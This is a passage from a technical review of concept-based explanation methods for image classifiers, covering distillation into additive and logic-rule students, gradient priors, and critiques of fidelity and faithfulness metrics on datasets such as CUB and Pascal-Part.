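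Even perfect completeness does not show what the concepts mean, which Kůr and colleagues say requires separate evaluation. For example, treating each axis of the rotated AlexNet layer as a concept would give perfect reconstruction and zero error, although those axes detect far fewer recognisable concepts than the original units. Completeness rules out important omissions, but an arbitrary set of concepts can be as complete as a useful one if it holds the same information.

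### Attaching words to discovered concepts

*Naming the Concepts Classifiers Rely On* (Akash, Bhusal et al., 2026) presents Language-Anchored Decomposition (LAD), a method meant to remove the need for people to name concepts afterwards. A language model first proposes 25 visual concepts for a class, such as "pointy ears" and "whiskers" for "cat". CLIP, a vision-language model, then estimates how well each phrase fits each part of an image. LAD keeps these estimates fixed as the table of amounts and learns only the directions *W* that best rebuild the classifier's activations. For a new image, it keeps *W* fixed and calculates the amounts from the classifier's activations alone.

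LAD, tested with a ResNet-34 on 500 ImageNet classes, scored 0.973 for insertion and 0.902 for deletion. FACE scored 0.952 and 0.939, and CRAFT scored 0.918 and 0.808. When LAD learned the amounts freely instead of taking them from CLIP, accuracy stayed the same but the deletion score fell sharply. The words therefore affect which directions LAD finds.

Like the ablation of named units, these scores do not show that the names are right. The percentage that LAD displays beside each concept is the concept's share of the rebuilt activations, but it is easy to misread as a share of the class score.

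Starting from a list of words also brings back some of TCAV's original limitation, because the language model may not propose everything the classifier relies on. A list for "shovel" might well omit ski trousers, for example. LAD would then have no direction with that name, and the factorisation could represent ski trousers only through the concepts on the list.

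## An additive student: splitting a network's score among object parts

TCAV and CRAFT work on a classifier's own activations. Distillation instead trains a student model whose output a reader can break into parts. *Explaining Neural Networks Semantically and Quantitatively* (Chen, Chen et al., 2019) distills image classifiers into a student whose output is a sum with one term per concept. For a photograph of a bird, the terms show how much of the score came from the head, the torso and other parts.

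### One weight per concept, for each image

The student imitates one of the teacher's logits. It needs a detector for each concept, which gives a score *y*ᵢ for how strongly the concept is present. A network *g* then takes in the image *I* and outputs a weight αᵢ for each concept:

*ŷ* ≈ *b* + Σᵢ αᵢ*y*ᵢ, where (α₁, …, αₙ) = *g*(*I*)

Here *ŷ* is the teacher's logit and *b* is a bias, the same for every image. The product αᵢ*y*ᵢ is concept *i*'s contribution. Training adjusts *g* and *b* to reduce the distillation loss:

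*L* = (*ŷ* − *b* − Σᵢ αᵢ*y*ᵢ)²

Training needs no new labels because the target is the teacher's output. Chen and colleagues use the logit because a probability would also depend on the other classes' scores.

The weights can differ from image to image. A teacher might rely mainly on the head to recognise a standing bird and more on the wings to recognise a flying one. The formula looks like a linear model, but the weights come from *g*, a 152-layer ResNet in the experiments.

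### The published bird example

In the main experiment, Chen and colleagues used the teacher's own units as concept detectors. The teachers were trained with an extra loss that pushes each unit in the last convolutional layer to respond to a single part of an animal. Chen and colleagues named each unit after the part where it was active, then added up the contributions of all units with the same name. For one photograph of a bird, the result was as follows.

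| Part | Share of the contributions |
|---|---|
| Torso | 47.4% |
| Head | 17.8% |
| Where head and torso join | 15.1% |
| Where body and tail join | 10.1% |
| Wing | 7.1% |
| Legs and feet | 2.5% |

If the contributions totaled 20, the torso would contribute 9.48 and the legs and feet 0.5. A bird with a total of 2 could have the same percentages, so the percentages don't measure how confident the teacher was.

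Two rows belong to units that respond where parts meet, and the method cannot divide their contributions between those parts. The head's share could therefore be anywhere from 17.8% to 32.9%, and the torso's from 47.4% to 72.6% if "body" means the torso. Like a heatmap, the percentages do not show which property of a part mattered. This teacher only had to distinguish birds from random images, so the example is little evidence of how a network separates two species of sparrow.

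### Biased interpretation

When Chen and colleagues trained the student on the distillation loss alone, it usually concentrated the score on a few concepts and assigned almost none of it to most of the strongly active units. They call this biased interpretation and compare it to overfitting, because *g* is far more flexible than the task requires.

Their remedy is a second loss that pulls the weights towards rough prior weights *w*, which they estimate for each image from the teacher's gradients:

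Loss = *L* + λ(*t*) · *D*(α, *w*), where λ(*t*) = β/√*t*

Here *t* counts passes through the training data, β sets the strength of the prior, and *D* measures how much the two sets of weights differ. If a concept should only count in favour of the class, as a head should for "animal", the weights must be positive, and *D* is the cross-entropy between the two sets after each is scaled to sum to 1. Otherwise, *D* is the squared distance between them after each is scaled to length 1. Both versions compare only the proportions of the weights, so the distillation loss determines their overall size.

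Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the prior weights depend on strong assumptions, so they let the prior fade. But it fades slowly, with λ falling from 10 on the first pass to 1 on the hundredth when β = 10.

They estimate the prior weights in one of two ways, depending on where the concept scores come from.

The concept score *y*ᵢ is the sum of a teacher unit's activation map, and *w*ᵢ is the logit's average gradient over the positions of that map. Averaging the gradient can rank units in the wrong order. Suppose each map has four positions, and a beak unit and a wing unit each have activation 3 at one position and 0 elsewhere. The beak's gradient is 2 at its active position and 0 elsewhere, while the wing's gradient is 1 everywhere. Multiplying activation by gradient at each position and summing gives 6 for the beak and 3 for the wing. Using the average gradients, 0.5 and 1, gives 1.5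 for the beak and 3 for the wing, which reverses their order.

**Other outputs of the same network.** If one network predicts many attributes, the concept scores can be its other outputs. The investigator takes a layer that all the outputs share, nudges its activations in the direction that raises concept *i* fastest, and divides the change in the target by the change in the concept:

*w*ᵢ = Δ*ŷ*/Δ*y*ᵢ = (∇*ŷ* · ∇*y*ᵢ) / ‖∇*y*ᵢ‖²

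For example, if the gradient of "young" is (−3, 1) and that of "grey hair" is (1, 0), the prior weight is −3. Apart from the scaling, this weight is TCAV's directional derivative, and it can be wrong for the same reason. In the earlier example of red plumage and bright light, redness would get a weight of 0.5, although it had no effect on the logit.

### Object parts: same fidelity, different explanations

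The object-part experiment used photographs of birds, cats, cows, dogs, horses and sheep from the Pascal-Part dataset. For each animal, Chen and colleagues explained four teachers: an AlexNet with 256 units in its last convolutional layer, and three VGG networks with 512 units in theirs. The baseline was a student trained without the prior. They compared the two students in detail in a 2018 preprint of the paper. Each cell below gives the result without the prior, then with it.

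| Teacher | Teacher's accuracy | Student's accuracy | Relative deviation | Entropy of contributions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 93.9% | 91.6%, 92.6% | 0.050, 0.046 | 3.84, 5.14 |
| VGG-M | 94.2% | 93.5%, 93.6% | 0.044, 0.039 | 5.02, 5.81 |
| VGG-S | 95.5% | 95.3%, 95.4% | 0.045, 0.039 | 4.08, 5.83 |
| VGG-16 | 95.4% | 96.7%, 95.6% | 0.036, 0.041 | 4.39, 5.93 |

Relative deviation is the average gap between the student's output and the teacher's logit, as a fraction of the logit's range. It measures fidelity better than accuracy does, because accuracy compares the student with the true labels. The student for VGG-16 was 1.3 points more accurate than its teacher, so it must have classified some images differently. The researchers also chose the student's decision threshold to maximise its accuracy.

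The entropy measures how widely the contributions are spread:

*H* = −Σᵢ *c*ᵢ log *c*ᵢ, where *c*ᵢ = |αᵢ*y*ᵢ| / Σⱼ |αⱼ*y*ⱼ|

The entropy is 0 if one concept has all the credit and highest if all concepts have equal credit. Assuming natural logarithms, an entropy of 3.84 corresponds to about 47 equally credited units, and 5.14 to about 170.

The prior changed the explanations a great deal but barely affected fidelity, so fidelity scores would not have revealed the biased interpretation. But a wide spread is not evidence of faithfulness either, because a faithful explanation of a teacher that relies on only three units should have low entropy. Chen and colleagues call the entropy an indirect measure.

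Their most useful test compares the contributions with ablations. For the dog class, they switched off all the units assigned to a part, recorded how far the logit fell, and rescaled the drops to add up to the logit. The table gives the student's average error for each part as a fraction of the average output.

| Student | Eye | Mouth and nose | Ear | Torso | Leg | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
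| No prior | 0.399 | 0.267 | 0.045 | 0.027 | 0.084 | 0.164 |
| Prior, β = 10 | 0.202 | 0.140 | 0.033 | 0.032 | 0.092 | 0.100 |
| Prior, β = 25 | 0.181 | 0.153 | 0.037 | 0.019 | 0.053 | 0.089 |

The stronger prior cut the average error by nearly half. This is evidence that it makes the explanations more faithful, although the eye's contribution was still off by 18% of the average output. The reference values can also be wrong. If the teacher can recognise a dog by either its eyes or its nose, removing only one barely changes the score, and rescaling then shifts the credit to other parts.

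Another measure in the paper, the conditional entropy of the explanation, is much less informative. It also favours the prior, but its "true" contributions are the prior weights multiplied by the concept scores and rescaled, so a student trained towards those weights will naturally agree with them.

### Explaining one face attribute by others

For the second experiment, Chen and colleagues trained a VGG-16 to predict 40 face attributes in the CelebA dataset. They used the students to explain "attractive", "heavy makeup", "male" or "young" in terms of the other 39 attributes. Weights could be negative here, so the absence of an attribute could raise a class's score, as the absence of a goatee did for "attractive".

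With β = 3,000, the students' average accuracy was 87.4%, compared with 90.2% for the teacher. Accuracy fell most for "attractive", from 81.5% to 76.8%. On average, the prior also made the students slightly worse at matching the teacher's logits. Students given smaller random subsets of the attributes matched the teacher less well.

The part ablations have no equivalent for faces. The evidence that the prior improved the face explanations comes from the conditional entropy, a measure that itself includes the prior.

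### Many ways to split one score

The underlying problem is that different terms can add up to the same sum. Suppose the detectors score a bird's head 2 and its torso 3, the bias is 0, and the teacher's logit is 10.

| Weights (head, torso) | Head's contribution | Torso's contribution | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 2) | 4 | 6 | 10 |
| (5, 0) | 10 | 0 | 10 |

Both students have a distillation loss of 0, although one gives the torso 60% of the credit and the other gives it none. Every other pair of weights for which 2α₁ + 3α₂ = 10 also gives a loss of 0. With 512 concepts, each image supplies one equation for 512 unknowns. *On Identifiability in Transformers* (2019) similarly proves that a model's output often does not uniquely determine its attention weights, the input-dependent weights in many language models.

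If the weights were fixed, more photographs would determine them. Suppose a second bird scores 3 for its head and 1 for its torso, and its logit is 8. The only fixed weights that fit both birds are (2, 2). A logic rule that applies to every image benefits from the same restriction. But a student with image-specific weights can use (5, 0) for the first bird and (0, 8) for the second. One network produces the weights for all images, which limits how freely they can vary, but weights that are easy to learn need not be faithful.

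Fixed weights do not protect against bad concepts. *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models* (Schmalwasser, Blunk and colleagues, 2026) shows that meaningless random mixtures of a network's activations can serve as "concepts" and still give competitive accuracy. With enough mixtures, a classifier can recover the original activations. The problem is not limited to concepts. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) tested two incompatible algorithms as explanations of the same small network and found perfect implementations of both inside it.

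### What the gradient prior settles

The prior distinguishes between the two students above. If the teacher's gradients are equal for head and torso, the squared-distance form of *D* is 0 for the weights (2, 2) and 0.59 for (5, 0).

However, consider a student that follows the prior exactly and also matches the logit. Its weights must be

αᵢ = *w*ᵢ(*ŷ* − *b*) / Σⱼ *w*ⱼ*y*ⱼ

This is the gradient estimate rescaled to add up to the right total, and anyone with access to the teacher can calculate it without training a student. If the student's split differs from the prior, the distillation loss gives little reason to trust it over the prior, because the loss constrains only the total for each image. The dog experiment should therefore have included the rescaled prior as a second baseline, since the student would be unnecessary if the rescaled prior matched the ablations equally well.

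The student's prior depends on much the same assumption as a related method, which takes a feature's importance to be proportional to its gradient. In an appendix, the preprint calls that method's assumption "quite problematic" for explaining single images.

### An opaque source of weights

*Towards Robust Interpretability with Self-Explaining Neural Networks* (Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola, 2018) studies classifiers with the same form, a sum of concept scores, each multiplied by a weight that depends on the input. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola point out that, without further constraints, such a model is no more interpretable than any other deep network. They therefore penalise any difference between the weights and the model's sensitivity to its concepts throughout training.

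For example, suppose *g* always sets the head's weight to 10 divided by the head's score and every other weight to 0. The explanation attributes the whole output to the head, but doubling the head's score halves its weight, so the output stays at 10.

*Contextual Explanation Networks* (Al-Shedivat, Dubey and Xing, 2017) describes how such a model can arise. If the network that produces the weights has enough information to predict the answer by itself, it can encode the answer in the weights and ignore the concepts. Chen and colleagues' *g* had enough information in the object-part experiment, because its input was the teacher's last convolutional feature map, which is all that the teacher's remaining layers receive.

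This also undermines their reading of the student's errors. They treat the gap between student and teacher as the part of the teacher's knowledge that the concepts cannot express, an idea close to completeness. But free weights can scale a single non-zero concept score to almost any logit, so a small gap may only show that *g* has learned to compute the teacher's prediction itself.

Al-Shedivat and colleagues propose two safeguards. One builds every image's weights from a small shared dictionary. The other penalises weights that predict the answer without the concept scores. To detect this during training, the model combines one image's weights with other images' concepts. The same swap would be an easy test of a finished student. If its outputs barely change, they hardly depend on the concepts.

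FaCT avoids the problem because its image-specific weights come from the classifier's own layers, so no second network sets them. For an ordinary classifier, an investigator can at least check individual claims by changing the image. *CE-FAM* (2025) estimates concept contributions by masking units, and acknowledges that the true contributions are unavailable. But it also examines a ResNet-50 that had mistaken an indigo bunting for a goldfinch, and masking the yellow regions of the photograph corrected the answer. This supports the claim that the yellow regions caused the mistake, although masking them removed their shape and texture as well as their colour.

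### A constraint that stays in place

In *Towards Black-Box Explainability with Gaussian Discriminant Knowledge Distillation*, Haselhoff, Kronenberger and colleagues object that Chen and colleagues' prior restrains the weights only early in training. They replace the weights with probability distributions and keep the constraint throughout.

Their teacher detects people, and a separate network scores each image for six concepts: torso, hand, foot, leg, arm and head. For each concept, they fit one bell curve to the scores of images that show a person and another to the scores of images that do not. The concept's contribution is a log likelihood ratio:

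contribution of concept *j* = log [*p*(*z*ⱼ | person) / *p*(*z*ⱼ | no person)]

where *z*ⱼ is the concept's score. Suppose head scores average 4 for people and −4 otherwise, with a standard deviation of 4 in both cases. A score of 6 then contributes (10² − 2²)/(2 × 4²) = 3, which multiplies the odds of "person" by about 20. The student's logit is the sum of the six contributions plus a constant for how common people are.

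So far, nothing in this model depends on the teacher. The distillation step adds a network that shifts and stretches the curves for each image so that the output matches the teacher's, with a penalty for moving them away from the data. The output's correlation with the teacher's confidence rose from 0.69 to 0.81. Most of the adjustment was to "foot" and "leg", whose scores form two clusters that a single bell curve fits badly.

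This design lets a reader see how far the student had to bend the curves for a given image. But the constraint is only a penalty, and Haselhoff and colleagues chose the weakest one they tried because it gave the best match to the teacher. They acknowledge that the student could ignore the concepts altogether in the worst case. The sum also treats the concepts as independent within each class, so it can count a visible arm and its hand as two separate pieces of evidence.

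The evaluation doesn't establish faithfulness. After distillation, each concept's contribution correlates better with the teacher's confidence, and for "head" the correlation rises from 0.35 to 0.53. But training the student to match the teacher would tend to produce this increase whether or not the teacher used heads.

### Decision trees over part units

*Interpreting CNNs via Decision Trees*, by Zhang, Yang and colleagues and also published in 2019, does without the weight-giving network. It starts from the same kind of part units and uses the teacher's gradients directly. If the layers above those units only take weighted sums and set negative values to zero, the logit for any one image is exactly a weighted sum of the units' activations plus a remainder, and the weights are the gradients. The preprint's appendix criticises this method, although the two papers share a lead researcher,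 Quanshi Zhang.

Zhang and colleagues simplify this to one activation and one gradient per unit, which gives each training image its own list of weights. A program then repeatedly merges images with similar lists. Each merged group is represented by a "decision mode", a single set of weights that covers only the units that matter most for that group. The merges form a tree with a few general modes near the top and individual images at the bottom. To explain a new image, the investigator follows the branches whose weights best match the image's gradients.

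On CUB, the researchers ignored the species labels and treated all the photographs as one class, "bird". Their VGG-16 teacher was 96.5% accurate.

| Level of the tree | Number of modes | Accuracy | Overlap with the image's own contributions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2nd | 5 | 91.5% | 0.21 |
| 10th | 64 | 88.3% | 0.28 |
| 100th | 430 | 88.9% | 0.37 |
| Single images | – | 85.3% | 1.00 |

The last column compares each unit's contribution under the mode with its contribution under the image's own gradients, so it is 1 for single images by definition. The five general modes classify more accurately than the single images, but they describe individual decisions worst. Zhang and colleagues explain that they build the modes only from images of the target class, so finer modes fit those images more closely without getting better at rejecting images of other classes.

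The modes did better at the level of parts. The average error, measured against ablations of the units for breast, forehead, nape and tail, was 1.3% of the average logit for the five general modes and 0.9% at the 100th level. These figures can't be compared with the errors for dogs, because the published formula averages signed errors, so overestimates and underestimates can cancel out.

The tree has less room than the additive student to produce a spurious explanation, because its weights come from the teacher's gradients and many images share them, but it inherits any errors in those gradients. Both methods also depend on the part names. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the extra loss only roughly ties a unit to one part, and that unrelated things sometimes activate the unit. The loss also works poorly with the skip connections in ResNets, so neither group used it to explain a ResNet.

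## Logic rules for bird species: distillation from probed concepts

Chen and colleagues' student could ignore its concepts because the network that set its weights also received the teacher's activations. A student that receives only concept scores cannot bypass them this way. In *Dividing and Conquering a BlackBox to a Mixture of Interpretable Models*, Ghosh, Yu and colleagues (2023) distil an image classifier into several such students and turn their answers into logic rules, which join concepts with AND, OR and NOT. Their procedure, "route, interpret, repeat", leaves some images without a rule.

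### What the rules can mention

One of the teachers Ghosh and colleagues use is a ResNet-101 that identifies CUB's 200 species with 88% accuracy. They average each activation map of its last convolutional block and train probes to predict 108 bird attributes from the averages. They keep an attribute only if its probe's accuracy or AUROC exceeds 0.7 on validation images. The AUROC is the probability that the probe scores a random image with the attribute higher than a random image without it, so guessing gives 0.5.

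For a rare attribute, a probe that always answers "absent" would pass on accuracy but fail on AUROC, where it scores 0.5. The filter removed at most three of the 108 attributes for this teacher, since one of the students used 105.

The students receive only the scores that pass the filter, so their rules cannot contain anything else. If the network represents an attribute in a form the probe cannot detect, no rule will contain it, however much the network relies on it. The rules also leave out anything missing from CUB's list, which describes birds and not their surroundings. If the network recognises red-winged blackbirds by the reeds, the students still have to predict its answers from attributes such as shoulder patches and wing colours. The filter also lets through attributes that the network encodes but never uses.

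### The loop

Each round produces one student.

1. A selector, which is a small neural network, turns an image's concept scores into a number between 0 and 1. If the number is at least 0.5, the image goes to the student.
2. The student, another small network, predicts the species from the concept scores. It learns to match the teacher on the images it receives.
3. For the remaining images, subtract the student's output from the teacher's. The difference is the residual.
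4. Train new final layers, on top of the teacher's frozen earlier layers, to reproduce the residual on those images.
5. Use the resulting network as the teacher for the next round, with a new selector and a new student.

The selector π*ᵏ* and the student *gᵏ* learn together. In round *k*, the loss for an image *x* with concept scores *c* is

*Lᵏ*(*x*, *c*) = ℓ(*fᵏ⁻¹*(*x*), *gᵏ*(*c*)) · π*ᵏ*(*c*) · ∏_(i<k) (1 − π*ⁱ*(*c*))

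where *fᵏ⁻¹* is the current teacher. The last two factors give the probability that the image gets past every earlier selector and stops at this one, so images that go elsewhere count for little. The function ℓ mainly measures how far the student's class probabilities are from the teacher's. It also compares the student with the true species, with a weight of 0.1 against 0.9 for the teacher, so the student is not purely an imitation. A further term penalises attention spread over many concepts, which should keep the rules short.

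The selector could keep the loss low by accepting hardly any images. Ghosh and colleagues therefore divide the average loss by the coverage ζ, the average of the selector's outputs, and require a minimum coverage τ:

minimise [(1/*m*) Σⱼ *Lᵏ*(*x*ⱼ, *c*ⱼ)] / ζ(π*ᵏ*), subject to ζ(π*ᵏ*) ≥ τ, where ζ(π*ᵏ*) = (1/*m*) Σⱼ π*ᵏ*(*c*ⱼ)

Here *m* is the number of training images. Suppose that, in the first round, the student's mismatch ℓ is 0.1, 0.2, 1 and 3 on four images. Selecting only the first image gives a risk of 0.1, selecting the first two gives 0.15, and selecting all four gives 1.075. Without the coverage requirement, the selector would choose only the easiest image, but τ = 0.5 requires it to choose at least two.

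During training, a penalty of λ · max(0, τ − ζ)² replaces the strict requirement. Half of the training objective is an ordinary loss over all images, without a selector, because the student might otherwise specialise in the wrong images before it has learned anything useful.

The loop stops when the students cover at least 90% of the images or when the residual network's accuracy falls below 70%, since rules distilled from a less accurate network would explain a poor classifier.

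The subtraction in step 3 can reverse the original network's ranking of two species. Suppose the original network gives a held-back photograph a logit of 6 for "bay-breasted warbler" and 5 for "chestnut-sided warbler", and the first student gives 4 and 1. The residuals are 2 and 4, so the next teacher learns to score the chestnut-sided warbler higher. The true labels in the loss should discourage such reversals, but every student after the first still imitates a network trained on residuals. The rules from these later students are therefore weaker evidence about the original classifier.

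### From a warbler to a rule

The published warbler example uses a different teacher, a vision transformer, which processes an image as a set of patches and is not a convolutional network. Take a photograph of a bay-breasted warbler, and suppose the first selector gives it 0.3 and the second 0.8. It goes to student 2, which answers "bay-breasted warbler". For each species, the student has an attention weight for every concept, learned during training. A program uses these weights to write the rule:

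1. Keep the concepts whose weights for this species are at or above the 99th percentile, which is about two of the 108, and set the other scores to zero.
2. Run the student again. If the answer has changed, lower the percentile by one and repeat.
3. Once the answer matches the original one, join the remaining concepts into a rule, each marked as present or absent.

The students' rules used different concepts for the same species. For bay-breasted warblers, only student 1's rules include a solid belly, only student 2's a multicoloured back, and only student 4's grey legs. Models with a single student used the same concepts for every bay-breasted warbler.

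The rules for the ResNet-101 are much longer. Its first student needs about 85 concepts, on average, to classify a golden-winged warbler correctly. For the rhinoceros auklet, student 3 needs about 80 concepts with the ResNet and 6 with the transformer. A rule with 85 of the 108 attributes is nearly a full description of the bird, so a reader cannot tell which details mattered.

Long rules are also sensitive to probe errors. If each probe were right 95% of the time and their errors were independent, all the conditions in a ten-concept rule would be correct for about 60% of birds, and all those in an 85-concept rule for about 1%. The student can tolerate some errors because it is a neural network that weighs the scores. The written rule simplifies the student, which is already a simplification of the teacher.

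### Accuracy and coverage

Ghosh and colleagues compared their students with several bottleneck models, including the post-hoc concept bottleneck, which Mert Yuksekgonul and colleagues introduced in 2022. This model keeps a trained network's activations, scores each concept by its direction in the activation space, and fits a simple classifier to the scores. A hybrid version adds a residual, a second classifier that works directly on the activations.

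| Model | ResNet-101 | Vision transformer |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 88% | 92% |
| Six students, on the images they cover | 86% | 91% |
| Six students and final residual, on all images | 84% | 90% |
| Concept bottleneck | 65% | 86% |
| Concept bottleneck with a logic-rule student | 71% | 88% |
| Post-hoc bottleneck | 76% | 85% |
| Post-hoc bottleneck with a logic-rule student | 80% | 89% |
| Post-hoc bottleneck with a residual | 85% | 91% |

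Each student had a coverage target of 20%. Together, the six covered 90% of the test images for the ResNet and 95% for the transformer. The targets need not sum to the combined coverage, because the coverage formula counts every training image, including those that earlier students already covered.

The students' 86% accuracy covers only the images with rules, whereas the teacher's 88% covers all images, so the two figures are not directly comparable. The 86% and 84% together imply that the final residual network was right on about two-thirds of the remaining tenth of images. The teacher also did badly on such images. If it did equally badly, it must have been right on about 90% of the images with rules, four points ahead of the students. More than a quarter of its mistakes would then be on the tenth of images without rules, and mistakes are often what people most want explained.

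These figures also measure accuracy, not fidelity, so they do not show how often the students repeat the teacher's mistakes.

For the transformer, Ghosh and colleagues also measured the completeness of the ten concepts with the most attention. Completeness was 0.9, compared with 0.75 for the post-hoc bottleneck with a logic-rule student. They attribute the higher score to specialisation, since each student can emphasise different concepts for the same species. Even so, the teacher may use other information correlated with these concepts.

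### Setting concepts to zero

In another test, Ghosh and colleagues set the ten most important concept scores to zero. With the transformer as teacher, the six students' accuracy fell by 53%. It fell by 42% for the post-hoc bottleneck and 28% for the ordinary bottleneck, both with logic-rule students. Ghosh and colleagues present these results as evidence that the concepts are faithful to the prediction.

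But this test sets the student's inputs to zero and measures the student's predictions, without involving the original classifier. The result shows that the students depend on the concepts they give the most attention, not that the classifier does. The students' dependence is still worth checking, because attention weights could misdescribe even the student. In the blackbird example, setting "red shoulder patch" to zero could ruin the student's accuracy while the classifier continued to rely on the reeds.

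The test is hard to interpret even as a comparison between students. A larger drop may mean that the attention weights identified the right concepts, or that the student had fewer other concepts to use.

An investigator could test the classifier by removing the same concepts from its activations, or by changing the bird in the photograph, and comparing the drop in its score with the drop in the student's. Removing concepts would again depend on the probes having found the right directions. Ghosh and colleagues acknowledge that their concepts may not reflect causal effects.

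### Correcting concepts by hand

A person can also replace a student's concept scores with the correct labels. Ghosh and colleagues did this for the images handled by the last two students, which tend to be harder. With the transformer, correcting 20 concepts raised accuracy from 91% to 96%. Like the zeroing test, this changes only the student's input, so the original classifier would still make the same mistakes.

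The visible attributes may also account for less of the improvement than they seem to. In *Now You See Me (CME)*, Kazhdan, Dimanov and colleagues (2020) trained a linear classifier on the correct CUB attribute labels, without images. It identified 96.4% of test birds, and the 32 most important labels were enough for over 96%. They used Koh and colleagues' species-wide labels, which almost identify the species by themselves, so someone who corrects them is partly revealing the species. The same applies to the 96% above if the cleaned labels in that experiment were also species-wide.

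Kazhdan and colleagues also corrected concepts for a separate bottleneck model, and its accuracy rose considerably. They conclude that the images do not contain enough information to learn the necessary concepts. A simpler explanation is that the labels are species-wide, so they include the colours of parts that are hidden in the photograph.

### Removing a background shortcut

In the Waterbirds experiment, Ghosh and colleagues knew which shortcut to look for. They pasted CUB birds onto new backgrounds, mostly placing landbirds in forest or bamboo and waterbirds on oceans or lakes. A ResNet-50 trained to tell the two groups apart learned to use the background. It recognised 96% of waterbirds on water but only 67% of those on land.

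This time, the concept list included the backgrounds. When the network misclassified a waterbird on land as a landbird, the student's rule contained "forest". This is better evidence of faithfulness than the results on ordinary CUB images, because the difference in accuracy between backgrounds independently shows that the network uses them. The result also depended on someone suspecting that the network used the background and adding it to the list. With only CUB's own attributes, the rule would have attributed the error to some part of the bird.

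The researchers then added layers to remove the background's effect on the network's activations, and retrained the network. New probes for the background concepts all scored below the 70% threshold. Students distilled from the repaired network recognised waterbirds with accuracies of 89% and 91% on the two backgrounds, and their rules no longer included the background concepts.

The filter removed the background concepts before the students were trained, so no rule could have included them, whatever the network was doing. Their absence from the rules is therefore not evidence that the repair worked. The students' even accuracy is also weaker evidence than it seems, because they no longer had access to background scores. The fall in the probes' accuracy is more informative because the probes test the network itself, although a shortcut could survive in a form they cannot detect. The best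 test is to compare the repaired network's own accuracy on land and on water.

### How much the attributes account for

Kazhdan and colleagues ask whether a given set of concepts can account for a classifier at all. They call a network *f* concept-decomposable if

*f*(*x*) ≈ *q*(*p*(*x*))

where *p* turns an image into concepts and *q* turns the concepts into a class. Their method, concept-based model extraction (CME), builds *p* from probes, using whichever layer predicts each concept best. It then trains *q*, a linear model or a decision tree, to reproduce the network's answers.

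They first tested it on simple drawings of shapes. One network was trained to identify the shape, and another to identify both shape and size. The extracted models matched the networks' answers on 100% and 99.3% of test images. On CUB, the network was an Inception-v3 with 82.7% accuracy. The extracted model matched 74.4% of its answers and was 70.8% accurate. Kazhdan and colleagues conclude that the bird network is not concept-decomposable and must use information outside the 112 attributes.

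The conclusion may be right, but poor probes could also produce low fidelity, and these probes got at least four attributes wrong on a quarter of the test images. High fidelity would not have been conclusive either, because two classifiers that usually name the right species will usually agree, regardless of how they reach their predictions. Koh and colleagues' bottleneck model, which was never trained on this network's outputs, matched 77.5% of the network's predictions, more than the model extracted from the network did.

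*ELUDE* (Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues, 2022) sets a stricter test by using people's yes-or-no attribute labels for each image instead of probe scores. It trains a linear model to reproduce a network's predictions from these labels alone, with a penalty that keeps the number of attributes small. On CUB, this model reproduced only 26.6% of a ResNet-18's predictions.

The gap between 74.4% and 26.6% has several possible causes besides the different networks. Individual CUB labels are noisy, and the linear model learned from only about 3,500 photographs of 200 species. A yes-or-no label also carries less information than a graded score. Probe scores can also contain information about the species beyond the named attribute, a problem called leakage (see the next section).

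The labels accounted for only 29.4% of the answers from Koh and colleagues' bottleneck model, which should have done much better because it predicts the species from attribute scores. Ramaswamy and colleagues also compared the ten most important attributes for each species in their linear model with those in the bottleneck model's weights. On average, the two lists shared only two attributes.

ELUDE then accounts for what the labels miss by adding a few unlabelled directions from the network's last feature layer:

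class scores = *W*ᵀ*a* + (*U*ᵀ*V*)ᵀ*f*

Here *a* holds the attribute labels, *f* holds the network's features, and the number of rows in *U* limits the number of extra directions. The method fits *W* first because, if it fitted both parts together, it could copy the network's last layer and ignore the attributes. This order favours the attributes, because it credits them with everything they can predict, including answers the network reached through something correlated with them.

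With eight extra directions, ELUDE could reproduce over 80% of the bottleneck model's answers. The ResNet-18 needed about 32 directions to approach the best achievable result. Some directions seemed to represent a single species, such as one that responded to *Geococcyx*, the roadrunner, which was never identified from the attribute labels alone.

Attributes reproduce more of a network's classifications when the classes are few and broad. Six attributes, such as sky and floor, reproduced 95.7% of the classifications of a network that labels scenes as indoor or outdoor. With 16 types of scene, the figure fell to 46.2%, although the network's own features could reproduce 78.0% on the same images. Fine-grained bird classification is therefore hard to explain with any fixed list of attributes.

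### Adding a residual or discarding it

The mixture of students leaves only particular images unexplained, whereas the post-hoc bottleneck with a residual adds an unexplained term to the score of every image, and that term can outweigh the concepts. Suppose the concepts give one species of sparrow a score of 3 and another a score of 1, and the residual adds 0 and 4. The model chooses the second species, even though the concepts listed as its explanation favor the first.

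On CUB, the residual raised the accuracy of the ResNet-101's post-hoc bottleneck from 76% to 85%, so it must have changed the answer for at least 9% of images. A reader therefore needs to see the residual's contribution next to those of the concepts.

A method published in January 2026 discards the remainder altogether. Gong, Zhang and Dou (2026), in *Concepts from Representations*, start from the image encoder of CLIP, which represents images and phrases in the same space. They use a sparse autoencoder to find recurring features, and language models to put the features into words and rate them. A program then chooses the set of phrases that best reconstructs the image representations. Each image becomes a weighted sum of a few phrases:

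*I* = Σⱼ *w*ⱼ*c*ⱼ + ε

where *I* is the image's representation, *c*ⱼ is the representation of phrase *j*, and ε is the remainder. The method drops ε and trains a linear classifier on the sum. Phrase *j* then contributes *w*ⱼ times a fixed amount to each class, and apart from a constant these contributions add up exactly to the score.

Discarding the remainder barely changed accuracy on CUB. Accuracy was 84.80% without it, compared with 84.54% for a linear classifier on the full representation. With a smaller encoder, the figures were 72.01% and 72.14%.

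However, the language model that rates the phrases has instructions to give low scores to shortcuts, such as background descriptions. This makes sense for building a new classifier but not for explaining an existing one, because it removes "reeds" from the list whether or not the classifier uses them. The high accuracy makes the problem worse, because if the full representation identifies some species by their habitat, that information may remain in the weighted sum, labelled as a bird part. Gong and colleagues asked 39 volunteers to rate the explanations, but the volunteers could judge only whether the phrases fitted the image and seemed relevant to the class.

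### Tying the student to the teacher

Designers of a distillation method also have to decide whether to let the concept detectors change while the student learns to match its teacher. *ConceptDistil* (Bento, Moreira and colleagues, 2022) compares both options for models that detect fraudulent transactions. Its student multiplies each concept score by a weight that depends on the input, much like Chen and colleagues' student. Fidelity is defined as 1 minus the average gap between the student's score and the teacher's. Fraud analysts supplied the labels for testing the concepts.

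| Training, with a neural network as teacher | Fidelity | Concept AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Concepts and student together | 97.1% | 77.2% |
| Concepts first, then student | 94.7% | 78.1% |

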